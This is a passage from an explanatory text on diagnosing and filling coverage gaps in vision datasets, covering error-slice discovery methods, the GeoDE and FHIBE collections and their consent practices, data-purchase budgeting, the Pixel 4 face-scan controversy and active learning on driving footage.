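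The researchers then collected images that matched each description, whether or not the model had failed on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object's class. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images to test.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
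| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The students also often disagreed. All three who saw the same group gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups from Domino or PlaneSpot.

A description that fitted more of the images was no more likely to be correct. To see how this can happen, suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians, whether or not they carry umbrellas. Among 1,000 people with umbrellas, it misses 100, and a method that groups similar errors could easily return 20 of them. All 20 images would show a missed pedestrian with an umbrella, although umbrellas don't affect the error rate. A team should therefore test each description on images chosen without regard to the model's errors before it pays for more training data.

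### Successors that use vision-language models

Newer methods often describe the images first and look for errors afterwards. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses GPT to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, and to label every image with them. It then searches for combinations of labels on which the model performs poorly, skipping any combination with fewer than 10 images. For one detector on KITTI, it found 4,808 such combinations of three labels.

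Some of those slices may have low accuracy by chance. If a classifier is right on 90% of images, a random set of 10 has a 7% chance of including at least three errors, which would put its accuracy 20 points or more below average. A search through thousands of small combinations will produce many such results.

HiBug2 can also suggest slices that the test set may lack, which can help a team decide which test images to collect. It either replaces one label in a known weak slice with a similar one or prompts GPT for label combinations that are likely to be difficult. In object detection, performance on the 40 combinations suggested by the first method was 64.6% below the overall level, compared with 18.0% below for the second.

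GH-ESD, from researchers at Apple, uses full descriptions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model proposes the descriptions, and a vision-language model scores from 0 to 1 how well each object fits them. GH-ESD keeps a description only if errors become more common as the score rises. The researchers also tried a version that uses rank correlation, which remained stable with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

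To test it, three experts defined 21 kinds of detection error, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these errors and to a similar set for segmentation, the task of outlining objects. For each kind of error, an average of 73% of the ten objects GH-ESD ranked highest were correct matches, compared with 63% for HiBug2. GH-ESD also produced 102 slices instead of 3,666, leaving a team far fewer to check. However, the test was easier than real use because Zhang and colleagues replaced all predictions outside the defined slices with correct answers.

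*CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a model that first predicts concepts people can understand, such as a visible attribute, and then uses them to predict the label. Researchers can then trace a wrong label to a wrong concept. The method does not need a separate language model to explain the errors, but it requires a model built this way.

### Changing one factor

Slices usually differ in several ways at once. Night pictures from the crossing may also show more rain, fewer children and faster cars. In a controlled test, researchers change one factor in each image and keep everything else the same, as with the darkened copies described earlier.

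Such a test also needs fewer people, because each person appears in both versions. Suppose recall drops from 90% to 85% because the detector misses 8% of the people only in the second version and 3% only in the first. Detecting this drop with 80% power takes about 340 people, compared with 680 in each of two separate slices.

The edit must not change anything else that affects the model. An image generator asked to turn day into night might also alter a pedestrian's clothes or blur their outline. One check is to run the images through the same software without changing the lighting. If recall still falls, the editing itself is lowering it.

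The edited images should also give similar results to matched real ones, as the darkened copies mostly did. The original label must still be valid too. If an edit removes every trace of a person, a detector can't be expected to draw a box around them.

When editing is impractical, researchers can match existing images instead. In *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) did this with 24,424 pedestrians from a driving simulator. They paired pedestrians from two subsets of the data by similarity in distance, visibility, size and position. They then discarded poor matches and compared average performance between the two matched groups. Some of the simulator's 3D pedestrian figures had worse results than others, but the figure itself was the likely cause in only some of these cases.

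The same method could help explain why detectors miss children more often than adults. If the gap is 20 points overall but only 4 between children and adults of the same size in the image, size probably accounts for most of it. But matching accounts only for recorded factors. If children also tend to stand behind parked cars and nobody recorded this, the comparison could be misleading.

### Dividing up a drop in performance

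When a model does worse in use than in its original test, the team may want to know how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar conditions. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the drop into three parts. Suppose the crossing's developers have these results:

| Condition | Share of original test | Share of use | Error in original test | Error in use |
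|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Dusk | 20% | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| Night | 0% | 20% | Unknown | 40% |

The average error rises from 7% to 18%. The method divides up this rise using a shared mix of conditions. Each condition's weight in the mix is proportional to pq / (p + q), where p is its share of the original test and q is its share in use. Here the mix is two thirds day, one third dusk and no night.

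1. With the original errors, moving to the shared mix raises the average from 7% to 8.3%. This part comes from seeing familiar but harder conditions more often.
2. Keeping that mix but using the errors from the crossing raises the average to 10%. Something has changed within the same conditions, such as the labelling rules.
3. Moving to the actual mix at the crossing raises the average to 18%. This part comes from conditions that were rare or absent in the original collection.

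The last step accounts for 8 of the 11 points. For images without recorded conditions, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two collections apart and give the most weight to images it cannot confidently place in either.

The method needs labelled images from where the model will be used, and it cannot show why the model fails on unfamiliar images. A model might have a 40% error rate at night because it never trained on night images, or because the camera records too little light.

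*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) covers cases where labels for the data a model sees in use are missing or late. The method 	recreates the changes seen in that data in older, labelled data, treating changes in the population separately from faults in the data. This generally improved estimates of current performance and of how much repairs would help. The worked example predicts which customers will leave a company, but a camera could have similar faults, such as a dirty lens.

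### Testing whether missing data caused the failure

Checking the labels is an easy first step. Several people should relabel a sample from the weak slice without seeing the model's answers. The sample should include examples the model got right as well as ones it got wrong, because correcting labels only where the model failed would overstate its accuracy.

The next check is whether human reviewers can do the task on the same images. They should see the same pixels as the model, but they can brighten or enlarge them because this adds no information. If they find nearly everyone the detector missed, the camera recorded enough information for the task. If they also fail, the sensor is probably the limit, although a model may sometimes detect patterns that people overlook.

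If the labelers worked from the same images, this check misses anyone they could not see, because that person has no label. At the crossing, the developers could avoid this by asking volunteers to walk across at known times, or by also recording with a thermal camera.

The most direct test is to retrain the model. The developers could train one copy with 1,000 extra night images and another with 1,000 extra day images, using the same number of training steps. They should repeat each run several times, because results vary between runs, and test both copies on night images of people who are not in the training data. Suppose night recall rises from 60% to 75% with the night images and to 62% with the day images. About 13 of the 15 points then come from the extra images being taken at night.

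Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison with HiBug2. They added either 500 images chosen from weak slices or 500 chosen at random, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Task and score | Original | 500 random images | 500 images from weak slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 78.0% | 81.7% | 83.9% |
| Detection, mAP | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.683 |

In classification, random images produced more than half of the gain, so a team without this comparison would have overestimated the benefit of targeting weak slices. In detection, random images hardly helped.

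Chen and colleagues also found that the worst slices of four detectors overlapped by 86% on average, which they attribute to the inherent difficulty of the task. But detectors trained on similar images would also share coverage gaps. One of the four was the repaired detector, which improved with 500 well-chosen images, so at least some of its errors were avoidable. Its scores cover the whole test set, so they do not show which slices improved.

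Another comparison is to give more weight to the slice's existing images. When Zhang and colleagues trained a detector further on all the bicycle images in COCO's training set, its mAP for bicycles rose from 27.2% to 28.6%. When they gave more weight to images with partly hidden bicycles, it reached 33.6%, so the training set already contained useful examples that had too little influence.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* makes a related distinction between errors caused by too few examples, by an unsuitable model and by information missing from the input. Each kind needs a different remedy, as the following table shows for the crossing camera.

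| Result | Likely cause | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Night images help much more than day images | Too few night examples | Collect more night images |
| Both help equally | Too few images overall | Collect more images of any kind |
| Extra weight helps as much as new night images | Too little influence in training | Reweight before collecting |
| Neither new images nor extra weight helps, but people succeed | Unsuitable model, misleading correlation or the wrong kind of night images | Change the model or examine its errors |
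| Neither helps, and people fail too | Too little information in the image | Change the camera or add lighting |
| Most of the gap disappears after relabelling the test images | Poor test labels | Check the training labels for the same errors |

Several of these causes can be present at once. A clear gain from adding night images does not prove that rarity was the only problem, because night scenes may also be harder and need more examples to reach the same accuracy. To separate these explanations, the developers could vary the numbers of day and night images and fit the slice scaling law described earlier.

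## Commissioning new images to fill gaps

If retraining tests show that a model lacks examples, a team can pay people to photograph what is missing. This costs far more per image than downloading pictures from the web, but the team can decide what the pictures show. The team can also use the new images as a test set, which helps find gaps but does not fill them.

A planned collection usually has six steps:

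1. Choose the conditions. The crossing camera's developers could use the 30 combinations that cover every pair on their list.
2. Set a quota for each condition. It should count different people and places as well as images.
3. Recruit photographers or subjects who can meet the quotas.
4. Obtain consent from everyone who is recognisable, and permission to use the pictures from whoever took them.
5. Check the images as they arrive, starting with a small batch so that misunderstandings come to light early.
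6. Hold some images back for testing. All the images of one person or place should go into either the training set or the test set, or the test score will be too high.

### GeoDE

*GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object, such as stoves, houses and toothbrushes. The researchers hired the data company Appen, and more than 4,500 of its contributors took the pictures in six regions: Africa, Central and South America, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia. The images cost $1.08 each, about $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time.

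The researchers wanted objects that look different around the world, but they had no balanced collection for identifying them, so they searched mainly through GeoYFCC, a large set of labelled web photographs. They trained a model on every region but one and picked out the labels on which it did much worse in the missing region. They also looked for labels where a model could guess the region from the picture. They then removed wild animals, which do not live everywhere, and merged labels such as "temple", "church" and "mosque" into "religious building".

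The collection covers 40 objects in six regions, with an average of 258 images for each of the 240 combinations. The counts range from 84 images of boats in the Americas to 670 of backyards in Africa. Contributors sent too few photos of stoves until the researchers defined a stove as a cooking surface that uses electricity, gas or induction. That wording could have discouraged people who cook over wood or charcoal from sending a photo.

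The instructions also required each object to be well lit, unobstructed, free of motion blur and large enough to fill at least a quarter of the picture. These rules make the labels more reliable but leave gaps in lighting, occlusion and motion. CLIP's errors on images from low-income homes were associated with blocked views, dim rooms and unfamiliar textures, and GeoDE can help mainly with the textures.

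CLIP, tested on GeoDE, correctly classified 85.8% of the European images and 78.7% of the African ones. Its accuracy on stoves was 95% for images from the Americas but 67% for those from East Asia.

### Training with GeoDE's images

Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested whether the new images improve a model. They trained one classifier on 38,353 ImageNet images and another on 8,533 ImageNet images plus 29,820 from GeoDE. Both training sets were the same size, so any gain came from the choice of images. For both classifiers, they trained only a new last layer on an existing network. The table shows accuracy on held-out GeoDE images.

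| Region | ImageNet only | ImageNet and GeoDE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% | 24.0 |
| East Asia | 63.3% | 86.4% | 23.1 |
| Southeast Asia | 67.3% | 86.5% | 19.2 |
| Americas | 68.6% | 89.1% | 20.5 |
| West Asia | 69.4% | 88.2% | 18.8 |
| Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% | 20.1 |

Accuracy rose by 20 points even in Europe, where it had been highest, so most of the improvement probably came from training on photographs taken in the same style as the test photographs. But the gap between Europe and Africa also narrowed, from 7.2 to 3.3 points. When the researchers added images from one region at a time, accuracy rose more in that region than in Europe, so the regional content helped too. Accuracy was still rising when they had used all the images.

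Dollar Street is a stricter test because other people collected it in a different way. On 13 kinds of object that appear in both collections, the reported average accuracy rose from 60% to 69%. A simple average of the 13 results gives a smaller gain, from 67% to 74%, so the reported figure probably gives more weight to objects with more images. Accuracy on light fixtures rose from 36% to 63%, but fell from 76% to 68% on dustbins and from 89% to 85% on stoves. The GeoDE images replaced ImageNet ones, so the classifier may have lost some useful examples. The results are broken down by object, not by income, so they do not show whether the gap between rich and poor homes narrowed.

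### FHIBE

GeoDE's contributors tried to keep people out of their pictures. Photographs of people require more safeguards, which makes them more expensive. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025) introduces FHIBE, a collection that Sony AI, Sony's research division, built from 10,318 images of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas.

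Participants sent in photographs of themselves, including old ones, and described what each showed. The records cover 16 types of scene, 6 lighting conditions and 7 kinds of weather, as well as pose, age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. A developer can compare results by lighting or scene as well as by demographic group. However, annotators from different companies agreed only about 70% of the time on visible attributes, and mislabeled conditions can make a real performance gap look smaller.

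FHIBE is for evaluation. Its terms forbid developers from training models on the images, with a narrow exception for tools that detect or reduce bias. The ban keeps the test fair by stopping developers from training a model on the images used to test it, but developers who use FHIBE to find a coverage gap have to get training images elsewhere.

### Consent and payment in FHIBE

The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that participants had to be adults and sign a consent form. Recruitment messages had to state the pay range and explain that the images would be public and that someone might misuse them, for example in deepfakes. Bystanders had not consented, so the researchers used an image generator to paint over them.

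Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony AI then has 30 days to remove their images, and it tells everyone who downloaded the collection to delete the old version. It replaces each removed image with a similar one where possible. Withdrawal does not affect publications or software that other people have already produced from the data.

The companies that recruited participants had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment was 12 times that. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony AI also required the companies to submit their advertisements for approval before recruiting anyone.

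Sony AI paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each. It released only 10,318 of them, so each released image cost about $30. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost about $450,000 more, raising the total to about $74 per released image. These figures exclude the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project.

Xiang and colleagues removed 6,868 images because they were poor in quality or broke the rules, and 5,855 because their consent or copyright forms were faulty. They removed another 3,848 because they suspected that the sender was not the person in the picture. The companies had offered more money for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which may have encouraged some senders to submit photographs of strangers. The suspicious images were more likely to show older or lighter-skinned people, so removing them made those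 groups scarcer in the dataset.

The plan was to include about equal numbers of people from 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, or about 40 people for each. But 44.7% of the images came from Africa and only 4.4% from Europe, and older people are also under-represented. If developers add skin tone and divide ancestry more finely, they get 1,234 combinations with a median of nine images each, far too few to measure a modest performance gap.

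The recruitment rules created new gaps because participants had to pass a short English test and could not be residents of mainland China, California, Illinois, Texas or Washington.

### What FHIBE revealed

The researchers tested existing models on tasks such as finding faces, outlining people and locating their joints. Models most often did best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry. They most often did worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But the pattern varied between models. One face detector did worst on a group of men of African ancestry, while another did worst on a group of men of European ancestry.

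The detailed records sometimes showed a more specific cause. Face verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, was less accurate for women. Xiang and colleagues traced this to the greater variety of women's hairstyles. A developer could make the model less sensitive to hair without collecting more photographs of women. Models that label the parts of a face did worse on older people largely because they were less accurate on grey and white facial hair.

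FHIBE also helps explain why studies of skin tone disagree. Models that detect people were more accurate for darker-skinned people on FHIBE, but more accurate for lighter-skinned people on FACET. For one of these detectors, the difference between skin tones was no longer significant when researchers used only FHIBE images that showed most of the body. Differences in how much of each person was hidden may therefore explain much of the apparent effect of skin tone.

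A model can do well on FHIBE and still do poorly on the street. People in FHIBE's photographs tend to be close to the camera and near the centre of the frame, and many models did better on them than on web photographs. FHIBE is also less varied than COCO, with a Vendi score of 69.6 compared with 86.2. The crossing camera's developers would still need test images of small, distant and partly hidden pedestrians.

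### Spending a limited budget

At these prices, a team has to choose which images to buy. Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, propose a method that estimates how much each slice would benefit from more images. It assumes that the loss on a slice follows a learning curve:

loss = b × n^(−a)

In this simpler form of the slice scaling law, n is the number of training images from the slice, b sets the height of the curve, and a sets how fast the loss falls.

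To fit the curves, the software trains the model on random subsets of different sizes and measures the loss on held-out images from each slice. It then looks for the purchases that minimise

Σ loss_i + λ × Σ max(0, loss_i / A − 1)

without exceeding the budget. Each loss_i is the predicted loss on slice i after the purchase, and A is the average loss beforehand. The second sum is a penalty for slices whose loss stays above A, and the team chooses λ to set how much this unfairness matters. The formula counts every slice equally, however common it is in use.

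Suppose the crossing camera's developers have 400 training images of cyclists at night and 400 of wheelchair users at night. They can afford 600 more, and both kinds cost the same. The fitted loss curves are 8n^(−0.5) for cyclists and 2n^(−0.2) for wheelchair users, so the current losses are 0.400 and 0.603.

The model does worse on wheelchair users, but their curve is flatter. The next image lowers a slice's loss by about a × loss / n:

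cyclists: 0.5 × 0.400 / 400 = 0.0005

wheelchair users: 0.2 × 0.603 / 400 = 0.0003

The added benefit for cyclists shrinks as the developers buy more of those images, so buying some of each kind gives the lowest average loss. The table compares four choices.

| Images bought (cyclists, wheelchair users) | Loss, cyclists | Loss, wheelchair users | Average loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.603 | 0.502 | 0.203 |
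| Equal numbers (300, 300) | 0.302 | 0.540 | 0.421 | 0.237 |
| Lowest average loss, λ = 0 (387, 213) | 0.285 | 0.554 | 0.420 | 0.269 |
| With the unfairness penalty, λ = 1 (111, 489) | 0.354 | 0.514 | 0.434 | 0.160 |

If the developers care only about average loss, they should buy mostly images of cyclists, which widens the gap. With λ = 1, each reduction in the loss on wheelchair users counts about three times as much (1 + 1/0.502), so most of the money goes to images of wheelchair users. The gap then shrinks by a fifth of its original size, and the average loss is only slightly above the lowest possible. Splitting purchases equally also gives almost the lowest average loss here, so the curves are mainly useful for reducing the gap.

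Tae and Whang compared their method with buying the same number of images for every slice. With 3,000 extra pictures of clothing in ten slices, the loss was 0.341 with their method and 0.355 with equal purchases. The average distance between a slice's loss and the overall loss was 0.173 with their method and 0.230 with equal purchases. The improvements were smaller for photographs of faces.

The cost of collecting face images can also vary by demographic group. Tae and Whang paid online workers 4 cents for each new face they found on any website, and none of that money went to the people pictured. Workers took an average of 105 seconds to find an Indian woman and 68 seconds to find a Black man, so the researchers treated images of Indian women as about 1.5 times as expensive.

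### When the learning curves mislead

Curves for small slices are noisy. In a test that started with 30 training images per slice, the points were widely scattered, but the method still produced a lower loss than buying the same number of images for every slice (0.475 against 0.508). However, the test used 500 held-out images per slice to measure loss, and a team with only 30 images of a rare condition is unlikely to have 500 more for testing. The pilot study by Rolf and colleagues also showed that such estimates can be unreliable.

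Images bought for one slice can also change the loss on others. When Tae and Whang added only white men to a set of faces, the loss fell for white women but rose for most other groups. They therefore buy images in batches, refitting the curves before choosing each new batch. In one test on a mixture of clothing and handwritten digit images, spending the whole budget at once lowered the average loss from 0.299 to 0.266 but raised the largest difference between a slice's loss and the overall loss from 0.691 to 1.169. Buying in batches lowered the average loss to 0.227 and the largest difference to 0.398.

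Even a refitted curve can exaggerate the benefit of buying more images. The curve falls towards zero, but the real loss may level off because of bad labels or a camera that records too little light. The method also assumes that new images will resemble the old ones. If the first 400 wheelchair users were photographed on many streets and the next 400 are all photographed at one hospital entrance, the curve will overestimate the improvement.

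### Face scans for Google's Pixel 4

Quotas can put pressure on the people who must meet them. In October 2019, the New York Daily News published allegations about contractors who were scanning faces for Google, which wanted people to be able to unlock its new Pixel 4 phone by looking at it. Two Google executives told colleagues in an email that the aim was a feature that "works across different skin tones and face shapes", according to The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* (2019).

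The contractors worked for a staffing agency, Randstad, and offered $5 gift cards. One unnamed former worker told the Daily News that the agency had sent a team to Atlanta to find Black people, including homeless people, because they were less likely to talk to the media. The worker added that no Google manager was present when the team got this order. Another said that contractors in California were told to look for homeless people and students, who would probably want the gift cards. Several workers alleged that Randstad managers had urged them to rush people through the consent forms and to say that the phone was not recording.

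Route Fifty's *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong* (2019) adds that Google allegedly set daily quotas and told the contractors to prioritize people with dark skin. Students who took part said they did not recall hearing Google's name. Fortune's *Why did Google offer black people $5 to harvest their faces?* (2019) reports that the contractors presented the scan as a "selfie game" in which people followed a dot on the screen.

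Google suspended the research and began an investigation. The executives called the alleged tactics "very disturbing" and said that Google had told the contractors to be truthful and obtain consent. A spokesman told The New York Times that Google encrypted the scans and would delete them after the research. In a later statement, which the television station WTSP published in full, Google said that the conduct had violated its training, scripts and policies on voluntary studies, and that it would do such work only on its own sites from then on. Google did not specify in the statement which of the allegations were true.

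FHIBE's rules address several of these problems. Sony AI told the recruiting companies not to reward participants for bringing in others, and to give only technical help with signing up, so that nobody would feel rushed through the consent form. It also excluded adults who might be unable to protect themselves from abuse. Such rules are easier to enforce online than on the street, but they also exclude people without a suitable camera or enough English. Higher pay does not remove all the pressure either, because someone with no money may find a generous offer hard to refuse.

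### Coverage and surveillance

Collecting images with proper consent can still harm people who did not take part. More pictures of a group can make face recognition work better on its members, and the police or a government could then identify them more easily. This matters most for groups already under close surveillance. Xiang and colleagues call this "hypervisibility", and give it as a reason to look for the specific cause of an error before collecting more images of a marginalised group.

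Leaving people out also has risks. Sony AI's *What If Fairness Started at the Dataset Level?* (2025) argues that people who are "unseen" in the data are more likely to be "mis-seen", meaning misidentified or misclassified, by the resulting systems. A face recognition system can mistake someone for a suspect even if its training data included no images of them.

The strength of the surveillance objection depends on the task. A pedestrian detector only has to find a person, and the crossing camera could do this without identifying anyone or storing faces. Better coverage of wheelchair users at night would then make them safer with little effect on their privacy. But the face recognition ability that makes the phone unlock reliably for its owner can also help someone else track that person.

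Consent, payment and the right to have their pictures removed later protect the people who supply the images. But their consent cannot cover other people on whom a company or government might use the system. Limits on use can help. For example, FHIBE's terms forbid using it to evaluate tools for law enforcement, but they bind only the people who download the collection, and Sony AI does not track what those people do with it.

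## Filling gaps from recorded footage and generated images

A team that already runs cameras may not need to commission photographs, because its own recordings may show the conditions its training set lacks. But a crossing camera that saves ten frames a second records 864,000 frames a day, most of them showing an empty road or ordinary traffic. *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning* (Greer, Antoniussen and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that an experienced annotator takes 114 seconds to draw a single 3D box. The team therefore has to choose a small share of the frames to label. If the recordings lack the condition too, an image generator may be able to produce images of it.

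### Choosing images by disagreement

Active learning lets a model's own uncertainty choose which unlabelled images people should label next. NVIDIA built a system of this kind for driving footage, which Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020) describe in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*. It works in five steps:

1. Train several detectors separately on the labelled images.
2. Run all of them on every unlabelled image, and score each image by how much their answers differ.
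3. Choose a batch of high-scoring images, if possible with a rule that avoids near-duplicates.
4. Have people label the batch.
5. Add it to the training set, retrain and repeat.

For each small patch of an image, a detector gives a probability p that an object of a certain class is centred there. Its uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when the detector is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. The score for the patch is then

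disagreement = H(average p) − average H(p)

Suppose two detectors process an image of a dark shape at the edge of the crossing. If one gives a probability of 0.9 that it is a person and the other gives 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the disagreement is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. If both give 0.5, the average is the same but the disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0. In the first case, the training images probably didn't settle how to classify the shape, and a label could. In the second, the image may contain too little information. The score is therefore higher for images where more data is likely to help, although it can't separate the two causes perfectly. An image's overall score is the highest disagreement in any patch for any class.

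The researchers first tested the system on 847,000 labeled images, hiding the labels from it. They trained detectors on 100,000 random images and then added 200,000 more. The mAP, averaged over several object sizes, was 73.4% when the added images were random, 75.3% when they were those with the most disagreement, and 68.0% when they were those with the least. The images with the most disagreement also contained more objects (4.77 million boxes against 3.70 million), so part of the gain may come from more labels per image.

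Choosing video frames only by score wastes labels, because neighbouring frames look alike and get similar scores. One diversity rule multiplies each image's score by the distance from its embedding to that of the nearest image already chosen. A frame that scores 0.5 at a distance of 0.1 counts for 0.05, while one that scores 0.3 at a distance of 0.8 counts for 0.24. In a smaller test with batches of 10,000 images, mAP was 69.7% with random images, 70.4% with the highest-scoring images and 71.3% with the best diversity rule. Some other diversity rules did slightly worse than scores alone.

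Another test let the system pick images that people had already labelled, so that difficult ones appeared in training more than once. After three rounds it had used 402,000 different images and reached an mAP of 73.2%, compared with 69.0% for a detector trained on the whole collection. The score for bicycles was 65.3%, up from 55.6%, while the score for cars was 0.4 points lower. The selected images must have helped by having more influence on training, not by adding information, because the whole collection already included them.

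### NVIDIA's test on night footage

Haussmann and colleagues then tried to fill a real coverage gap. Their training set of about 850,000 images had few night images with people or bicycles, but they also had 2 million unlabelled night images, found using each recording's metadata. Eight detectors scored these images, and the system selected the 19,000 with the highest scores, alternating between scores for people and scores for bicycles. Human experts separately chose 19,000 night images they expected to help most.

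The researchers held back a tenth of each selection for testing. They trained one detector on the original images plus the rest of the system's selection, and another on the original images plus the rest of the experts'. They repeated this with three different splits. The table shows how many points of mAP each detector gained over one trained only on the original images.

| Object | Test images from both selections: trained on experts' choice | Test images from both selections: trained on system's choice | Test images from experts only: trained on experts' choice | Test images from experts only: trained on system's choice |
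|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 1.36 | 5.94 | 2.28 | 3.18 |
| People | 0.74 | 3.28 | 1.28 | 1.35 |
| Cars | 0.62 | 1.07 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The paper gives the experts' gain for people as 1.1 in its text but 0.74 in its table. The system's gain is about three times the experts' by the first figure and 4.4 times by the second.

The choice of test images made an even larger difference. The system had selected half the images in the combined test, which favours the detector trained on similar images. When the researchers used only test images that the experts had chosen, the system's lead fell from 4.58 to 0.90 points for bicycles and from 2.54 to 0.07 for people. That test favours the experts' selection for the same reason, so matching it is a good result for the system. The two selections took about the same time to label. The experts had often picked long runs of similar frames from one video,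 which may have limited how much their images added.

Neither test used a random sample of night driving, so the size of the gain in ordinary use is unknown. The researchers also did not train a detector on 19,000 random night images, so the benefit over random selection is unclear.

All the detectors performed about the same on the original test set. Haussmann and colleagues concluded that this test set did not cover all real-world conditions. A team that relied on it alone would have decided that the new night images were useless.

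### Combining recorded conditions with active learning

A vehicle already records much of what a team needs to know about coverage, including the time of day, its speed and how sharply it turns. SEAD, a method by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, uses these records before it uses a model. The researchers tested it with a model that takes in camera images and plans the path the car should follow. They started with the 700 training clips in nuScenes, each about 20 seconds long, and selected 10% of them at a time:

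1. For the first 10%, they sorted the clips into 12 groups by day or night, sun or rain, and how much the car turned and changed its acceleration. They drew clips at random from each group in proportion to its size.
2. They trained the model and ran it on the remaining clips. They then chose the clips in which its representation of the road and other road users changed most from frame to frame.
3. From each of these clips, they kept only the longest run of frames with another road user less than 5 metres away.
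4. They retrained the model and repeated steps 2 and 3 for the last 10%.

The table compares the results with those from a random 30% of the clips and from all the clips. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would have hit something.

| Training clips | Path error, day | Path error, night | Collision rate, day | Collision rate, night |
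|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 m | 1.01 m | 0.27% | 0.14% |
| Random 30% | 0.72 m | 1.29 m | 0.26% | 1.25% |
| 30% chosen by SEAD | 0.59 m | 0.78 m | 0.20% | 0.30% |

With SEAD, the gap in path error between day and night was 0.19 metres, compared with 0.34 with all the clips and 0.57 with the random ones. But the collision rate at night was twice as high with SEAD as with all the clips. These rates are very uncertain, because only about 17 of the 150 validation clips show night if the share is the same as in nuScenes overall. The model also never controlled a car in these tests, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such measures may not reflect real driving.

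Much of SEAD's advantage came from its simplest step, sorting clips by recorded conditions. Without the steps based on the model's representations, this version cut the overall path error from 0.78 to 0.67 metres and the collision rate from 0.37% to 0.23%. The full method reached 0.61 metres and 0.21%. A team with reliable records could therefore try sampling evenly across time and weather before building anything more complicated.

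Active learning can also move labelling effort from common classes to rare ones. Greer and colleagues used a single model's uncertainty to choose clips from nuScenes, where cars make up 42% of the labelled objects and bicycles 1%. At 35% of the clips, their training set had fewer cars than a random selection (82,911 versus 108,562) and more trailers (9,591 versus 7,486). The mAP was higher (0.468 versus 0.447), and the difference between the best and worst classes was smaller. However, they ran each method only once, and random selection was slightly ahead at 25% of the clips. The study concerns class imbalance, so it does not show whether the method also finds unusual lighting or settings within a class.

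### Newer systems for searching driving footage

Instead of scoring clips one at a time, a team can estimate how much a whole group of them would help. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, introduce a method called MOSAIC that does this. In their main tests they grouped clips by city (Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore), ran small training experiments with each group, and fitted the curve

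gain = a × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

where n is the number of clips added from the group, a is the largest gain the group can bring, and τ sets how slowly the gain approaches that limit. The method then adds one clip at a time from whichever group promises the largest next gain.

Suppose a is 2 and τ is 500 for clips from tunnels, while a is 6 and τ is 3,000 for clips from busy junctions. The first tunnel clip adds about 2/500 = 0.004 and the first junction clip about 6/3,000 = 0.002, so the method adds tunnel clips first. After about 350 of them, the benefit of another tunnel clip has halved to about 0.002, and the method starts to add junction clips as well.

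MOSAIC matched the performance of training on all the data with 42% fewer clips. However, it selects clips to raise a single driving score that combines measures such as avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane, so clips of a rare condition are favored only as far as they raise that score. Within each group, the method also starts with the clips on which the current model scores highest, whereas active learning usually starts with the most difficult ones. A clip of a wheelchair user on a dark street might therefore come late in the ranking.

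Other systems search footage by description. A vehicle can record terabytes of data an hour, most of it routine, and *SMc2f* (2026) reports a rapid shift towards searching driving records in everyday language. *SearchAD* (2026) provides a benchmark for finding rare objects and scenes from a phrase or an example picture. The crossing's developers could search their recordings for "wheelchair user on a wet road at night" without waiting for their detector to return a low-confidence result for one.

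*nuReasoning* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to describe driving clips and rate from 1 to 10 how valuable they are as rare examples. A clip counts as valuable only if something unusual makes the recording car change its behaviour, for example by braking or waiting. This rule removes harmless oddities, such as a strange sculpture beside the road. It would also exclude a pedestrian in dark clothing whom the driver passed without noticing, though a safety team may need such clips.

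### What selection cannot find

No selection method can find what the cameras never recorded. If none of NVIDIA's 2 million night images had shown a wheelchair user, labelling all of them would not have filled that gap. Footage from vehicles that drive in only a few cities has the same limit, however many hours they record.

Selection by disagreement can also miss objects that are in the footage. If every detector gives a probability of 0.02 to a person in an unfamiliar posture, the disagreement is zero and the image gets a low score. This can easily happen when the detectors learned from the same images and so share the same coverage gaps. The method works best for conditions that the detectors partly recognise.

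Searching by description avoids this dependence on the detectors, but it relies on a vision-language model with its own coverage gaps. Labeling a small random sample of the footage as well is a simple precaution. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare conditions, but people checking the frames can spot objects that all the models missed.

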